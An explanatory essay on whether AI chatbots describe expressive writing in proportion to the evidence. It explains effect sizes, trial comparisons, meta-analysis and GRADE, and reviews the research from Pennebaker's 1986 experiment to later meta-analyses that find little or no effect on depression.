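# Do AI Chatbots Recommend Self-Help Techniques in Proportion to the Evidence? The Case of Expressive Writing

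## How evidence for a self-help technique is measured

People ask AI chatbots what to do about low mood, stress and grief, and the answers often include exercises that a person can do alone. One is expressive writing, in which a person writes about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a stressful event, usually for 15 to 30 minutes on several occasions. Researchers have run controlled trials of it since the 1980s, so a chatbot's advice can be compared with a measured benefit. Advice is proportionate when its prominence, its wording and the conditions it attaches match the size and certainty of the benefit in trials. Judging that requires knowing how researchers measure a benefit.

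Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I've been low since my breakup, what can I do?" The chatbot might recommend seeing friends and keeping regular hours, and add that some people get a little relief from writing about the breakup. It might instead put writing at the top of the list, as a good way to feel better. Or it might call expressive writing an evidence-based technique that will help the person heal.

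All three recommend the same technique, and whether it is a good choice depends on what else the person could do with the time. They differ in how they describe the benefit. "A little relief" and "will help you heal" are different claims about the same trials, and they can't both be right. Overclaiming means stating a benefit as larger, more certain or more general than the evidence shows.

A recommendation also has to fit the person, the problem and the format. Recommending a technique where nobody tested it, or where it did not work, is misapplication, and a chatbot can do this even when its wording is careful. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) pooled trials in physically healthy adults without post-traumatic stress disorder. Their average age was 28, 61% were students, and only 10% were patients with a diagnosed disorder. The results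 may carry over well enough to a student after a breakup, but they are a poor guide for a 70-year-old widower with severe depression. None of the chatbot answers included a question about how long the low mood had lasted or how bad it was.

### What a trial measures

Most people who feel low improve somewhat whatever they do. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, found that people on waiting lists for therapy improved by about a third of a standard deviation while they waited. In a before-and-after comparison, that improvement would look like an effect of any technique they were using. A randomised trial avoids this error by randomly assigning people to the technique or to a comparison group. The groups then start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a difference at the end comes from the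 technique or from luck.

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert the results to a common scale. The effect size d is the average score of the treated group minus that of the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and the writers end up 2 points better off, d is 0.2. Many papers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples, or use the general name standardised mean difference (SMD). All of these can be read the same way. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. But *Empirically Supported Treatment* (Tolin, McKay and colleagues, 2015) points out that psychologists have not agreed how large an effect must be for a treatment to count as working.

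Some reviews report a correlation, r, instead. Here r measures how closely a person's outcome goes with the group they were in, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The formula for converting r to d doubles r, then divides the result by a number that is slightly below one when r is small. *Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998), an early meta-analysis of 13 writing trials, reports both r = 0.23 and the equivalent d = 0.47. Anyone who compares an r from one review directly with a d from another will therefore think the first effect is about half its actual size. Doubling r assumes groups of equal size; *d_to_r*, a help page for statistical software, gives the general formula.

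### What the number means for a person

An effect expressed in standard deviations means little to someone seeking help with heartbreak, but two translations make it easier to understand. Both assume that scores in each group follow a bell-shaped normal curve with the same spread, and both use the function Φ, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x.

Pick one treated person and one untreated person at random. The chance that the treated person is doing better is

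Φ(d/√2)

The √2 is there because both people's scores vary, so the gap between them, which averages d, has a spread of √2 standard deviations instead of one. With no effect, the chance is 50%. With d = 0.2 it is 56%, so knowing who did the exercise barely helps in guessing which of the two feels better. The 56% is not the share of people who benefit.

The number needed to treat is how many people must use the technique for one more of them to reach some definite goal, such as halving their symptoms, than would have reached it anyway. If c is the share who reach the goal without treatment, it is

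1 / (Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) + d) − c)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it converts a share of people into a position on the curve. The formula uses it to find where the goal lies, given the share c who recover anyway. It then shifts everyone by d and calculates the share who are now past the goal. Subtracting c leaves the extra recoveries per person treated, and one divided by that is the number needed to treat. *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d* (Furukawa and Leucht, 2011) gives a number needed to treat of 17 when d = 0.2 and 2 in 10 people respond anyway.

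| d | r | Chance that a treated person does better than an untreated one | Responders per 100 treated, if 20 per 100 respond anyway | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 53% | 23 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 56% | 26 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 64% | 37 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 71% | 48 | 4 |

The number needed to treat depends on c as well as d. At d = 0.2, it is about 13 if half of people recover without the treatment and about 41 if only one in twenty does. Another conversion method ignores c and gives a single number for each d. Furukawa and Leucht compared both methods with the actual counts from ten trials of antipsychotic drugs. The formula above gave a result within the plausible range in 35 of 36 cases, compared with 20 for the other method, which nearly always made the treatment look better than it was. Because those trials tested drugs for schizophrenia, the formula is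 only a sensible approximation for writing exercises. Cuijpers and colleagues provide a value of c for depression, where 17% of people in comparison groups halved their symptoms.

The fourth column may be the most useful for a chatbot. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* cites a review in which most patients and health professionals understood plain counts best. Most people can act on a statement such as "Out of 100 people like you, about 26 would improve a lot with this and 20 without it."

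### Compared with what?

An effect size measures the difference in outcomes between a treated group and a comparison group, so it grows when the treated group does better or the comparison group does worse. Cuijpers and colleagues gathered 333 trials of therapy for depression, with 41,480 participants. The effect was g = 0.63 when therapy was compared with usual care and g = 0.95 when it was compared with a waiting list.

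They also found that treated patients improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial, 1.44 and 1.52 standard deviations from start to finish. People in usual care improved by 0.64, while people on waiting lists improved by 0.37. So most of the extra benefit in waiting-list trials comes from untreated people improving less. Cuijpers and colleagues suspect that people on waiting lists put off helping themselves because they expect help soon, but the figures don't show why they improved less.

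Most trials of expressive writing use a stricter comparison. The control group also writes, for as long and on as many days, but about something neutral, such as the room they are sitting in. Both groups have given up the time, followed instructions and perhaps expected some benefit, so the difference between their results is the effect of writing about emotions. Tolin and Hupp, in *What Is Science-Based Therapy?*, retell a joke about a practitioner who gives patients a standard therapy while they wear a purple hat, sees them improve, and goes on to sell purple hat therapy. A trial that compared these patients with a waiting list would not show that the hat adds nothing, but one that compared them with patients who had the same therapy without the hat would.

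It is hard to estimate how much the stricter comparison reduces the measured effect of writing, because the trials that Reinhold and colleagues collected had control groups too similar to test this. Trials of therapy give a rough idea. *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems* reports an effect of 0.71 against waiting lists and 0.21 against other active treatments. The drop for writing could well be smaller, since an active treatment may itself help people and describing a room presumably doesn't.

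Neither comparison quite shows whether expressive writing would help the person with the breakup more than whatever they would otherwise do this week. Comparing it with a waiting list probably makes the benefit look too big, while a comparison with neutral writing leaves out any benefit that comes from sitting down and doing something about the problem. Still, the neutral-writing figure is the right one to quote if the claim is that putting feelings into words is what helps.

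### Pooling the trials, and the trials nobody sees

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise trials, which are usually the larger ones. Smyth used the standard method of weighting each trial by the inverse of its variance, so a trial with a tenth of another's variance gets ten times the weight.

That weighting suits a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the trials estimate one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect itself varies with each trial's people, instructions and topics, and it estimates the average of those effects. It adds the variance between trials to each trial's own variance before weighting. If a large trial has a variance of 0.01 and a small one has 0.10, the large trial counts ten times as much under the fixed-effect model. Under the random-effects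 model, it counts only 1.7 times as much if the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.35. The random-effects model therefore gives small trials more influence and produces a larger margin of error.

Reinhold and colleagues got the 0.35 for their main follow-up, but it fell to 0.06 when they left out a single trial with a suspiciously large effect. The spread is more persistent in therapy for depression. Cuijpers and colleagues estimated that 84% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce, and they could not explain most of it. An average over trials that differ so much is a poor guide to how well any one version of a treatment works.

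The average effect also depends on which trials are included. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* describes 4,281 meta-analyses of these therapies, one for each reasonable combination of inclusion rules and methods. Most found small to medium effects, and those of trials with waiting-list controls found larger ones.

Publication bias arises because researchers and journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. A review's inclusion rules cannot correct for this, because they cannot bring in trials that were never reported. Reviewers look for the bias with a funnel plot, which sets each trial's effect against its precision. Large trials should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly to both sides. If small trials with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. The trim and fill method estimates how many trials are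 missing, adds them as mirror images of trials on the other side, and recalculates the average effect.

When Cuijpers and colleagues made this correction, the overall effect of therapy fell from 0.77 to 0.43. The correction is crude, because small trials can show larger effects for other reasons, such as closer attention to each participant. But similar corrections have repeatedly lowered the estimated effect. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes a meta-analysis of 325 comparisons in which the effect fell from 0.63 to 0.31 once the researchers dropped waiting-list trials and trials at risk of bias, and adjusted for publication bias. Research on expressive writing seems less affected by publication bias. Reinhold and colleagues included dissertations and found no missing trials using trim and fill, although they could not obtain seven dissertations that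 might have qualified.

### How sure anyone can be

Guideline panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate their confidence in an effect. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains its four levels. High certainty means the panel is very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate. Low certainty means the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and very low certainty means it is probably markedly different.

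Randomised trials start with a high rating and non-randomised studies with a low one, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems. Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran the trials. For example, participants may know which treatment they got, which matters more when the outcome is their own report of their mood. Inconsistency means that the trials disagree. Indirectness means that the people or treatments in the trials differ from the ones in question. The fourth problem is publication bias, and the fifth is imprecision, meaning a margin of error too wide to support a firm conclusion.

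Whether a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible true values) is too wide depends on what one wants to be certain of. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers to set the smallest difference that patients would care about, then judge whether the true effect is above or below it. Their example is corticosteroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the smallest difference that matters is 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval is above it. If it is 10, part of the interval falls below it, so reviewers lower the certainty rating by one level.

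This is why a small effect can be certain and a large one uncertain. A single trial with 20 people in each group that finds d = 0.8 has an interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.4, so the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. Waiting-list comparisons or missing trials would add further doubt. Pooling 4,000 people from trials that agree narrows the margin to about 0.06 either way. Reinhold and colleagues had about that many, and without the one outlying trial their estimate for long-term depressive symptoms was within about 0.06 of zero. If reviewers find no other fault with such a result, they can be highly certain, in GRADE's terms, of "little to no effect".

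A chatbot's wording therefore has to match both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence for it. "May help a lot" suits a large but uncertain effect, and "helps a little" suits a small but well-established one. A chatbot that swaps these phrases overstates either size or certainty, even if every study it cites is real.

### What "evidence-based" means on an official list

The Society of Clinical Psychology, a division of the American Psychological Association, keeps the best-known list of psychological treatments and published its first criteria in 1993. As Tolin and colleagues describe them, a treatment is "well established" if at least two good trials, by different teams, show it to be better than a placebo or another treatment, or equal to an established one. A series of single-case experiments can also qualify a treatment as well established. A treatment is "probably efficacious"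 if two trials show it to be better than a waiting list. In both tiers, a treatment counts as better on "statistical significance alone".

Statistical significance is a poor measure of an effect's size because it also depends on the number of participants. With 30 people in each group, a difference must be about half a standard deviation to be significant, but with 1,000 in each group, d = 0.09 is enough, which is smaller than the value in the top row of the table above. The old criteria also set no limit on the number of failed trials. Tolin and colleagues point out that a treatment with two positive trials would still qualify as well established even if it did no better than placebo in five others and worse in ten.

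They proposed a replacement, which the society has adopted. Reviewers now start from systematic reviews of all the trials, rate the evidence with GRADE, and judge the strength of the effect separately. They also check whether symptoms fall, whether people function better, and whether the improvement lasts. They then give the treatment a weak, strong or very strong recommendation. According to Tolin and Hupp, only a handful of treatments have been through the new process, so many of the treatments with the label received it under the old rules.

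"Evidence-based practice" is broader still. The American Psychological Association defines it as combining the best research with clinical expertise and the patient's characteristics, so the definition includes how well a treatment fits the patient. When a chatbot calls a technique "evidence-based", it rarely makes clear which of these meanings applies. Tolin and Hupp, who work on such lists, fear that people have used and misused the phrase so often that it has lost its meaning.

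## What expressive writing is

The trials of expressive writing tested a particular procedure, which dates from four evenings in November 1983. James Pennebaker, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, had found in surveys that people who had never told anyone about a trauma reported more illness than people who had. Keeping the secret may have harmed their health, but people who keep secrets might also differ in other ways from people who talk. Pennebaker and Beall therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (1986).

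### The 1986 experiment

They randomly assigned 46 healthy psychology students, 34 of them women, to four groups. Each student wrote alone in a cubicle for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. Twelve described neutral things: their living room, their shoes, a tree, and the room they were sitting in. Eleven described the facts of an upsetting experience and left out their feelings. Twelve described their feelings about such an experience and left out what had happened. The remaining eleven described both the facts and their feelings.

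Students who wrote about upsetting experiences could write about the same one every evening or a different one each time. They marked their essays with a number instead of a name and put them in a box. About a quarter of the essays were about a death, and a fifth were about a boyfriend or girlfriend, usually a breakup. One woman wrote that she had taught her brother to sail and that he drowned the first time he went out alone.

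Before and after each session, a researcher who did not know which group the student was in took the student's blood pressure and asked them to rate eight moods from 1 to 7. At the end of the school year, the student health centre counted each student's visits for illness in the 11 weeks before the experiment and the 26 weeks after it began.

| What the students wrote about | Change in negative mood after a session (sum of ratings) | Illness visits per student, before | Illness visits per student, after |
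|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral things | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Facts only | +0.6 | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Feelings only | +1.7 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Facts and feelings | +3.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Students who wrote about both the facts and the feelings felt worst right after writing, yet they were the only group whose visits to the campus doctor did not go up. Some of the rise in the other groups reflects the longer second period. The eleven students who wrote about both made 6 visits afterwards, and at the neutral group's rate they would have made about 15. The founding result of this research is therefore a difference of roughly nine visits. The overall test gave p = 0.055, just missing the usual threshold of 0.05, although direct comparisons between this group and the others met it.

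Pennebaker and Beall called the results "promising rather than definitive". They had told the students after the last session that writing might improve health, which could have affected who went to the doctor. Some students had also taken up writing on their own. Later accounts were less careful. *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing* (Baikie and Wilhelm, 2005), a review for psychiatrists, lists the difference in doctor visits among the experiment's "significant benefits" without mentioning how close the result was.

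The benefit was also physical. Pennebaker and Beall measured mood only on the four evenings, when writing made it worse, and did not measure depression. A person who asks a chatbot about low mood is asking about the outcome with the weakest early evidence. *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process* (Pennebaker, 1997), a review of the first decade of research, listed five studies that found less distress or depression after writing and four that found no effect. Baikie and Wilhelm likewise judged the findings for emotional health less consistent than those for physical health.

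### The standard procedure

Later researchers mostly used a version of the instructions for writing about both facts and feelings. Pennebaker's review describes the procedure as follows.

1. The researcher asks the person to write about their very deepest thoughts and feelings on an extremely important emotional issue in their life. They may connect it to their relationships, their past or future, or the person they would like to be.
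2. The person writes alone for 15 to 30 minutes without stopping, and pays no attention to spelling, grammar or sentence structure.
3. They do this on three to five days, usually in a row, on the same subject or a new one each time.
4. They hand in the pages without a name, and nobody comments on them.
5. People in the neutral-writing group, who might describe how they use their time, leave out emotions and opinions.

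Some of these details seem to matter little. In Pennebaker's review, talking into a tape recorder worked about as well as writing. In one study, some students wrote on a toy pad that erased the words when they lifted the cover, and they reacted no differently from students who handed their pages in. There was also a weak trend for sessions spread over a longer time to work better than sessions packed into a few days.

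The choice of topic may matter more. Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014), in *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, note that many later trials told all participants to write about one specified event, such as their illness. Baikie and Wilhelm suspect that this is why some trials found no benefit, because participants who could choose their topic often wrote about something other than the problem that had brought them into the trial, and still improved.

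### Why it might work

An adviser who knew why expressive writing helps would know which parts of the procedure people could safely skip. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, but tests have not fully supported any of them.

Pennebaker originally proposed that holding back thoughts and feelings is physical work that strains the body over time, and that writing relieves the strain. If so, people should gain most from writing about things they have never told anyone. But Pennebaker's review cites an experiment in which people gained as much from writing about traumas they had already discussed as from writing about ones they had kept secret. Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996) had some participants write about traumas that had never happened to them. Those people can't have been suppressing their feelings about the trauma, yet their physical health improved too. Several trials found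 better immune function after writing, which is consistent with reduced strain but also with most other explanations.

The popular version of this idea, that writing lets off steam, fits the evidence even less well. It implies that people should feel relief when they finish writing, but participants in the 1986 study felt worse. Students who wrote about their feelings without describing what had happened also visited the doctor at least as often as those who wrote about trivial topics, such as their shoes.

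Another explanation is that writing helps by turning a jumble of memories into a story that makes sense. If so, people who benefit should use more causal words, such as "because", and insight words, such as "realise", over the days of writing. Pennebaker and colleagues built a computer program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, that measures the share of words in a text that belong to categories like these. In six writing studies, people whose use of causal and insight words increased had better physical health afterwards. So did people who used many positive emotion words and a moderate number of negative ones.

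That is a correlation, and people who are recovering for other reasons may well write clearer stories. Experiments that control how people express themselves are more convincing. In one that Pennebaker describes, one group of students expressed a trauma through movement, a second did so through movement and then writing, and a third did ordinary exercise. Both groups that expressed the trauma said they felt happier in the following months, but only the group that also wrote showed better physical health and grades. Smyth et al. asked some people to write about a trauma as a story and others to write about it in fragments. The fragment writers did no better than the comparison group, which is probably the best evidence that a connected account matters.

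More recent studies look for mediation, meaning that expressive writing changes people's words (or the thinking behind them) and this change improves their health. A full test has to show that expressive writing changes word use more than neutral writing does, and that the difference in health between the two groups shrinks once the analysis adjusts for those changes.

Hevey and Wilczkiewicz assigned 121 patients who had just had a heart attack to write about it, or about ordinary activities, for 20 minutes on three days. Three months later, the expressive writers reported a better quality of life (d = 0.42), but the groups did not differ in depression or anxiety. Among the expressive writers, larger increases in the use of positive words (r = 0.37) and of causal and insight words (r = 0.32) went with larger improvements in quality of life. This is a correlation within one group, though the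 paper's title presents it as mediation. It could also arise because patients who are recovering well have more cheerful things to write about.

Procaccia and Castiglioni (2022), in *The mediating effect of cognitive and emotional processing on PTSD and depression*, studied 77 women who had left abusive partners. They too tested for mediation only among the expressive writers, asking whether changes in word use explained why women with worse initial symptoms improved more. This analysis does not address why the expressive writers improved more than the comparison group. The study found that only negative emotion words mattered, whereas Hevey and Wilczkiewicz, studying heart patients, found that only positive ones did.

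Causal and insight words have been more reliable predictors. They also predicted changes in symptoms among 135 Italian hospital staff in *Linguistic Predictors of Psychological Adjustment in Healthcare Workers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Castiglioni, Caldiroli and colleagues, 2023). But a word count ignores context, as Castiglioni and colleagues acknowledge, so a sentence like "It ended because I'm unlovable" counts as causal reasoning.

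The exposure explanation comes from therapies in which people face a painful memory repeatedly until it distresses them less, a process psychologists call habituation. Written exposure therapy, which therapists use to treat post-traumatic stress disorder, is a separate treatment. If expressive writing works through habituation, people should do better when they return to the same event each day, and their reactions should fade from one session to the next. The 1986 results were mixed. In students who wrote about both facts and feelings, blood pressure jumped after the first session and fell after later ones, but across the experiment, mood worsened more after writing with each successive evening.

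*A Closer Examination of the Structured Written Disclosure Procedure* (2004) tested the exposure explanation directly by measuring how strongly people reacted to each session. Baikie and Wilhelm consider it some evidence for exposure, at least for emotional health. However, many people benefit even when they write about a different subject each day, and the sessions are far shorter than the 45 to 90 minutes that habituation is thought to need. Hevey and Wilczkiewicz also did not find that heart patients who came to use fewer negative words did better.

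Finally, expressive writing may be practice in regulating emotions. The writer calls up a strong feeling, finds it bearable and gains some control over it, so the source of the feeling should not matter much. *The impact of an emotionally expressive writing intervention on eating pathology* argues that only this account can explain the benefits of writing about imaginary traumas. That seems too strong, since someone who writes about an imaginary bereavement may still be thinking through a real one.

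There is little direct evidence that expressive writing improves emotion regulation. Jacques and Alves (2025), in *Effects of Reappraisal and Self-Compassion Expressive Writing on Emotion Regulation*, gave 66 students one of two modified sets of writing instructions, and both groups afterwards had less difficulty identifying and describing their feelings (d = 0.55). But every student did some form of expressive writing, so the change might have happened without it. *Leisure Activities* describes a trial in which students who wrote about a bad experience had fewer intrusive thoughts afterwards, and larger gains in working memory, than students who wrote about a good experience or a neutral subject. Better emotion regulation could explain that result, but so could having made sense of the event.

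Baikie and Wilhelm conclude that several processes probably combine to produce the effects of expressive writing. In *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, published 37 years after the first paper on the technique, Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023) write that the results are still hard to replicate and the necessary conditions still unclear. An adviser therefore has little basis for deciding which parts of the exercise to leave out.

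### How journaling differs

"Journaling" can mean almost any regular personal writing. NPR's *Feeling Lots Of….Feelings?* gives as examples a list of birds, a description of a holiday and notes on a dream. The Wall Street Journal's *The Power of Daily Writing in a Journal* profiles Charley Kempthorne, who has kept a journal since 1964 and writes between 1,000 and 3,000 words a day. The students who wrote about facts and feelings in 1986 averaged 340 words an evening, or about 1,400 words over the whole course, which Kempthorne can write in a day.

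| | Expressive writing in trials | Journaling as most people mean it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An upsetting experience or important emotional issue | Anything, often the events of the day |
| Content | What happened and the writer's deepest feelings about it | Whatever comes to mind |
| Session | 15 to 30 minutes without stopping | As long as the writer likes |
| Course | Three to five sessions, then an end | Often daily, for months or years |
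| Readers | Anonymous or private, with no reply | Usually private, sometimes shared |
| Style | No attention to spelling or grammar | Up to the writer |

The trial evidence applies only if an adviser preserves the features in the middle column. Including both facts and feelings has the most direct support, because the 1986 experiment varied it. The fixed end is easy to forget, and people who journal usually write without one. Kleon (2018), in *james pennebaker on therapeutic journaling*, quotes Pennebaker as saying he is not "a big fan of journaling every day", because too much writing in a difficult time can turn into rumination. He prefers to treat writing as an occasional course correction. This is the opinion of the person who devised the procedure, not a trial result.

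*Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress* (Vukčević Marković, Bjekić and Priebe, 2020) reports a trial from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic that used instructions closer to journaling. The trial randomly assigned 120 Serbian adults to five 20-minute online writing sessions or to whatever support they would otherwise use. The writers were told to write down any thoughts about their life in the pandemic, as they came. Their stress rose while the comparison group's did not, but the groups did not differ in depression or anxiety. A month later they no longer differed on any measure. The rise in stress may have come from the looser instructions or from writing about a crisis that was still going on, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

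Readers cannot tell from the name alone which practice someone is recommending. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Therapeutic Journaling* gives instructions for a four-day course much like the one in the trials. By contrast, a press article on the Association for Psychological Science website presents journaling in general as "essentially a panacea for modern life" and credits the claim to scientific studies. Pennebaker's own popular advice is looser than the research procedure. In the NPR piece, he suggests writing for as little as five minutes, on as little as one day.

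### From "try journaling" to the tested procedure

Suppose the person who has felt low since a breakup gets the answer "try journaling". They could reasonably buy a notebook and write in it every night about how the day went, which is not what the trials tested. Pennebaker, in *Writing and Health*, sets out the procedure for people who want to do it at home. Adapted to this person, the advice might read:

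> Choose the part of the breakup you can't stop thinking about, or something else that weighs on you more. On four days in a row, find a private place, set a timer for 15 minutes, and write about what happened and your deepest feelings about it. You can bring in your past, other relationships or the future you had expected. Keep going until the timer rings, even if you repeat yourself, and ignore spelling and grammar. Don't show it to anyone. You can tear it up afterwards. You may feel sadder for an hour or two after each session, and if a subject upsets you badly, switch to another or stop. It may help a little, but many people notice no lasting difference.

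The evidence justifies the last sentence. When Pennebaker and Beall asked the students who had written about upsetting experiences whether the experiment had affected them in the long run, only 7 of 31 gave a rating of 4 or more out of 7. Baikie and Wilhelm also list people with a recent breakup among the groups in which trials found only limited benefits. The line about not showing the writing to anyone applies to the chatbot too, because someone who types their four essays into the chat window will get replies, which are not part of the standard procedure.

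## How large the effect of expressive writing is

Since 1998, meta-analyses of expressive writing have produced estimates of its benefit ranging from about half a standard deviation to zero. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different people, outcomes and comparisons.

### The first estimate

Smyth pooled 13 randomised studies with 806 participants, all physically and psychologically healthy. The comparison groups wrote about neutral subjects, and Smyth counted only benefits that lasted at least a month after the writing. The average effect was d = 0.47, with a p-value below 0.0001. Smyth reported no confidence interval, but a fixed-effect interval for 806 people would run from roughly 0.33 to 0.61.

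One study with 40 participants, which measured no psychological outcome, pulled the average up. It found an effect of 2.06, more than twice as large as any other, and without it the average drops to 0.41. Smyth also checked whether the result depended on Pennebaker, an author of 8 of the 13 studies, and it didn't seem to. The five studies by other teams found slightly larger effects, averaging 0.57 against 0.42 for Pennebaker's.

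The 0.47 is an average of effects on outcomes such as doctor visits, blood tests, exam grades and mood. Smyth found effects of 0.68 on physiological measures such as immune function, 0.66 on psychological well-being, 0.42 on reported health, 0.33 on general functioning (such as grades or finding a new job) and 0.03 on health behaviours such as exercise and drinking.

The 0.66, which a person with low mood would naturally pick out, is unreliable. Results varied across the nine studies behind it far more than chance would explain. The published studies averaged 0.25 and the unpublished ones 1.04, the reverse of what publication bias produces, and Smyth could not explain the difference. "Well-being" included anxiety, sadness, intrusive thoughts and adjustment to college, but Smyth's list of outcomes contains no depression questionnaire.

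Distress rose by 0.84 from before to after the writing, a larger effect than the benefit for any of these five types of outcome. Later benefits were not larger in the studies where distress rose more, so feeling terrible after a session is no sign that the exercise is working.

Smyth concluded that the benefit was similar to or larger than that of other psychological, behavioural and educational treatments. This conclusion was reasonable given the evidence available in 1998.

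### Later reviews found less

Frisina, Borod and Lepore (2004) pooled nine studies of patients with physical or psychiatric problems. According to Reinhold and colleagues, the meta-analysis found a small benefit for physical health (d = 0.21) and no significant benefit for psychological health. Two further meta-analyses, by Meads and Nouwen (2005) and Mogk and colleagues (2006), included both healthy people and patients. Neither found a benefit for most of the physical or psychological outcomes it examined.

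*Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006), by far the largest collection, pooled 146 studies of healthy and ill people, including many dissertations. The average effect was r = 0.075, or d = 0.15, which was statistically significant but about a third of Smyth's. The effect on depression alone was almost the same, at r = 0.073. Frattaroli still thought the effect worth having, since writing is free, involves no medical procedure and needs no therapist.

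Reinhold and colleagues asked whether expressive writing reduces depressive symptoms, a narrower question that is closer to what people ask chatbots. Their review covered 39 trials with 4,009 participants, all physically healthy adults who had not been selected for trauma. Most comparison groups wrote about neutral subjects, and a few were on waiting lists. With the signs reversed to match Smyth's, so that positive numbers favour writing, the effect was 0.03 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) at the first follow-up, on average about six months after the writing. At a second follow-up, after about 16 months, it was again 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09).

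Two of these trials reported implausibly large effects. Reinhold and colleagues traced one, a benefit of 1.5, to a probable misprint and dropped it. The other, a benefit of 2.1, looked genuine, so they kept it. Removing it as well changes the average from a benefit to a harm of 0.01. The low average doesn't seem to be due to participants having no symptoms to reduce, because in about 40% of the comparisons the writing group's average score at the start was above the cut-off for mild depression. Reinhold and colleagues concluded that brief, unguided expressive writing should not count as a treatment for depressive symptoms, and suggested using it as the control condition in trials of other treatments.

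Guo (2023), in *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress*, reached a more favorable conclusion from a similarly sized set of trials. The 31 trials had 4,012 participants, who were either healthy or had symptoms too mild for a diagnosis, and all included a follow-up. The average benefit was g = 0.12, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

| Review | Trials | Who took part | Compared with | Outcome | Benefit (95% interval) |
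|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth | 13 | Healthy people | Neutral writing | Health, mood and functioning together | 0.47 (roughly 0.33 to 0.61) |
| Frisina and colleagues | 9 | People with physical or psychiatric illness | Mostly neutral writing | Physical health | 0.21 (significant) |
| Frattaroli | 146 | Healthy and ill people | Mostly neutral writing | All outcomes together | 0.15 (significant) |
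| Reinhold and colleagues | 39 | Physically healthy adults without PTSD | Neutral writing or waiting list | Depressive symptoms | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) |
| Guo | 31 | Healthy people and people with mild symptoms | Control groups | Depression, anxiety and stress together | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) |

Guo's result and the one for depressive symptoms differ less than the labels "works" and "doesn't work" suggest. Their intervals overlap, and even the favourable ends, 0.21 for Guo and 0.16 for depressive symptoms, are roughly at or below what Cohen called a small effect. Guo's result also averages over depression, anxiety and stress, so it could be positive even if depression didn't change. If the three counted equally and depression stayed the same, anxiety and stress would have to improve by an average of 0.18 to produce Guo's 0.12.

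The two reviews do disagree about timing, though. Guo found that the benefit appeared only after a delay. Reinhold and colleagues found a very small benefit right after the last session (0.09, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.15) and practically none months later. Only about a third of the trials had tested people straight away, and they suspected that the early benefit reflected which trials those were. An adviser therefore has no good grounds for promising either quick or delayed relief.

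Summaries of research can make an effect of 0.12 sound larger than it is. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, a web summary of Guo's paper, reports the number correctly but calls it "compelling evidence that expressive writing is a beneficial intervention". It also introduces expressive writing with the words "such as journaling", although the trials tested a much narrower procedure.

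### Why the estimate shrank

Early trials of expressive writing were small. The largest of the 13 in Smyth's collection had 130 participants, and only three of the 13 found a significant effect on their own. A trial needs 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, according to *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of expressive writing treatments* (Gerger, Werner and colleagues, 2021), a review of writing for trauma survivors. By the same calculation, it would need about 700 in each group to detect an effect of 0.15. Results from trials as small as Smyth's vary widely, and a few that overestimate the effect by chance can raise the average substantially.

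Luck is probably not the whole story, however. Even the lower end of Smyth's interval, 0.33, is well above 0.15.

The choice of statistical model does not explain why Smyth's estimate is larger than Frattaroli's. Smyth weighted each study by its precision, as a fixed-effect model does, whereas Frattaroli used a random-effects model. A random-effects model applied to the 13 results that Smyth lists gives an average of about 0.50, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. This interval is wider than Smyth's, and the estimate is, if anything, higher, because the small study with the very large effect counts for more. Smyth's choice of model therefore made the estimate look more certain than it was.

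Frattaroli's collection also had many more dissertations than Smyth's. Smyth searched for unpublished work by writing to the first authors of published papers, which produced eight more papers. The published and unpublished studies in Smyth's final set had almost the same average effect, 0.48 and 0.47. This offers only limited reassurance about publication bias, because writing to published authors was unlikely to turn up an unpublished dissertation from another university that had found no effect.

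Smyth also calculated a "fail-safe N" of 199, the number of missing studies with no effect that would make the average non-significant, and judged it unlikely that missing studies would compromise the result. Frattaroli's average over 146 studies was indeed still significant, but it was two-thirds smaller than Smyth's. A fail-safe N concerns only whether an effect differs from zero, so it can't rule out that the effect's size is overestimated.

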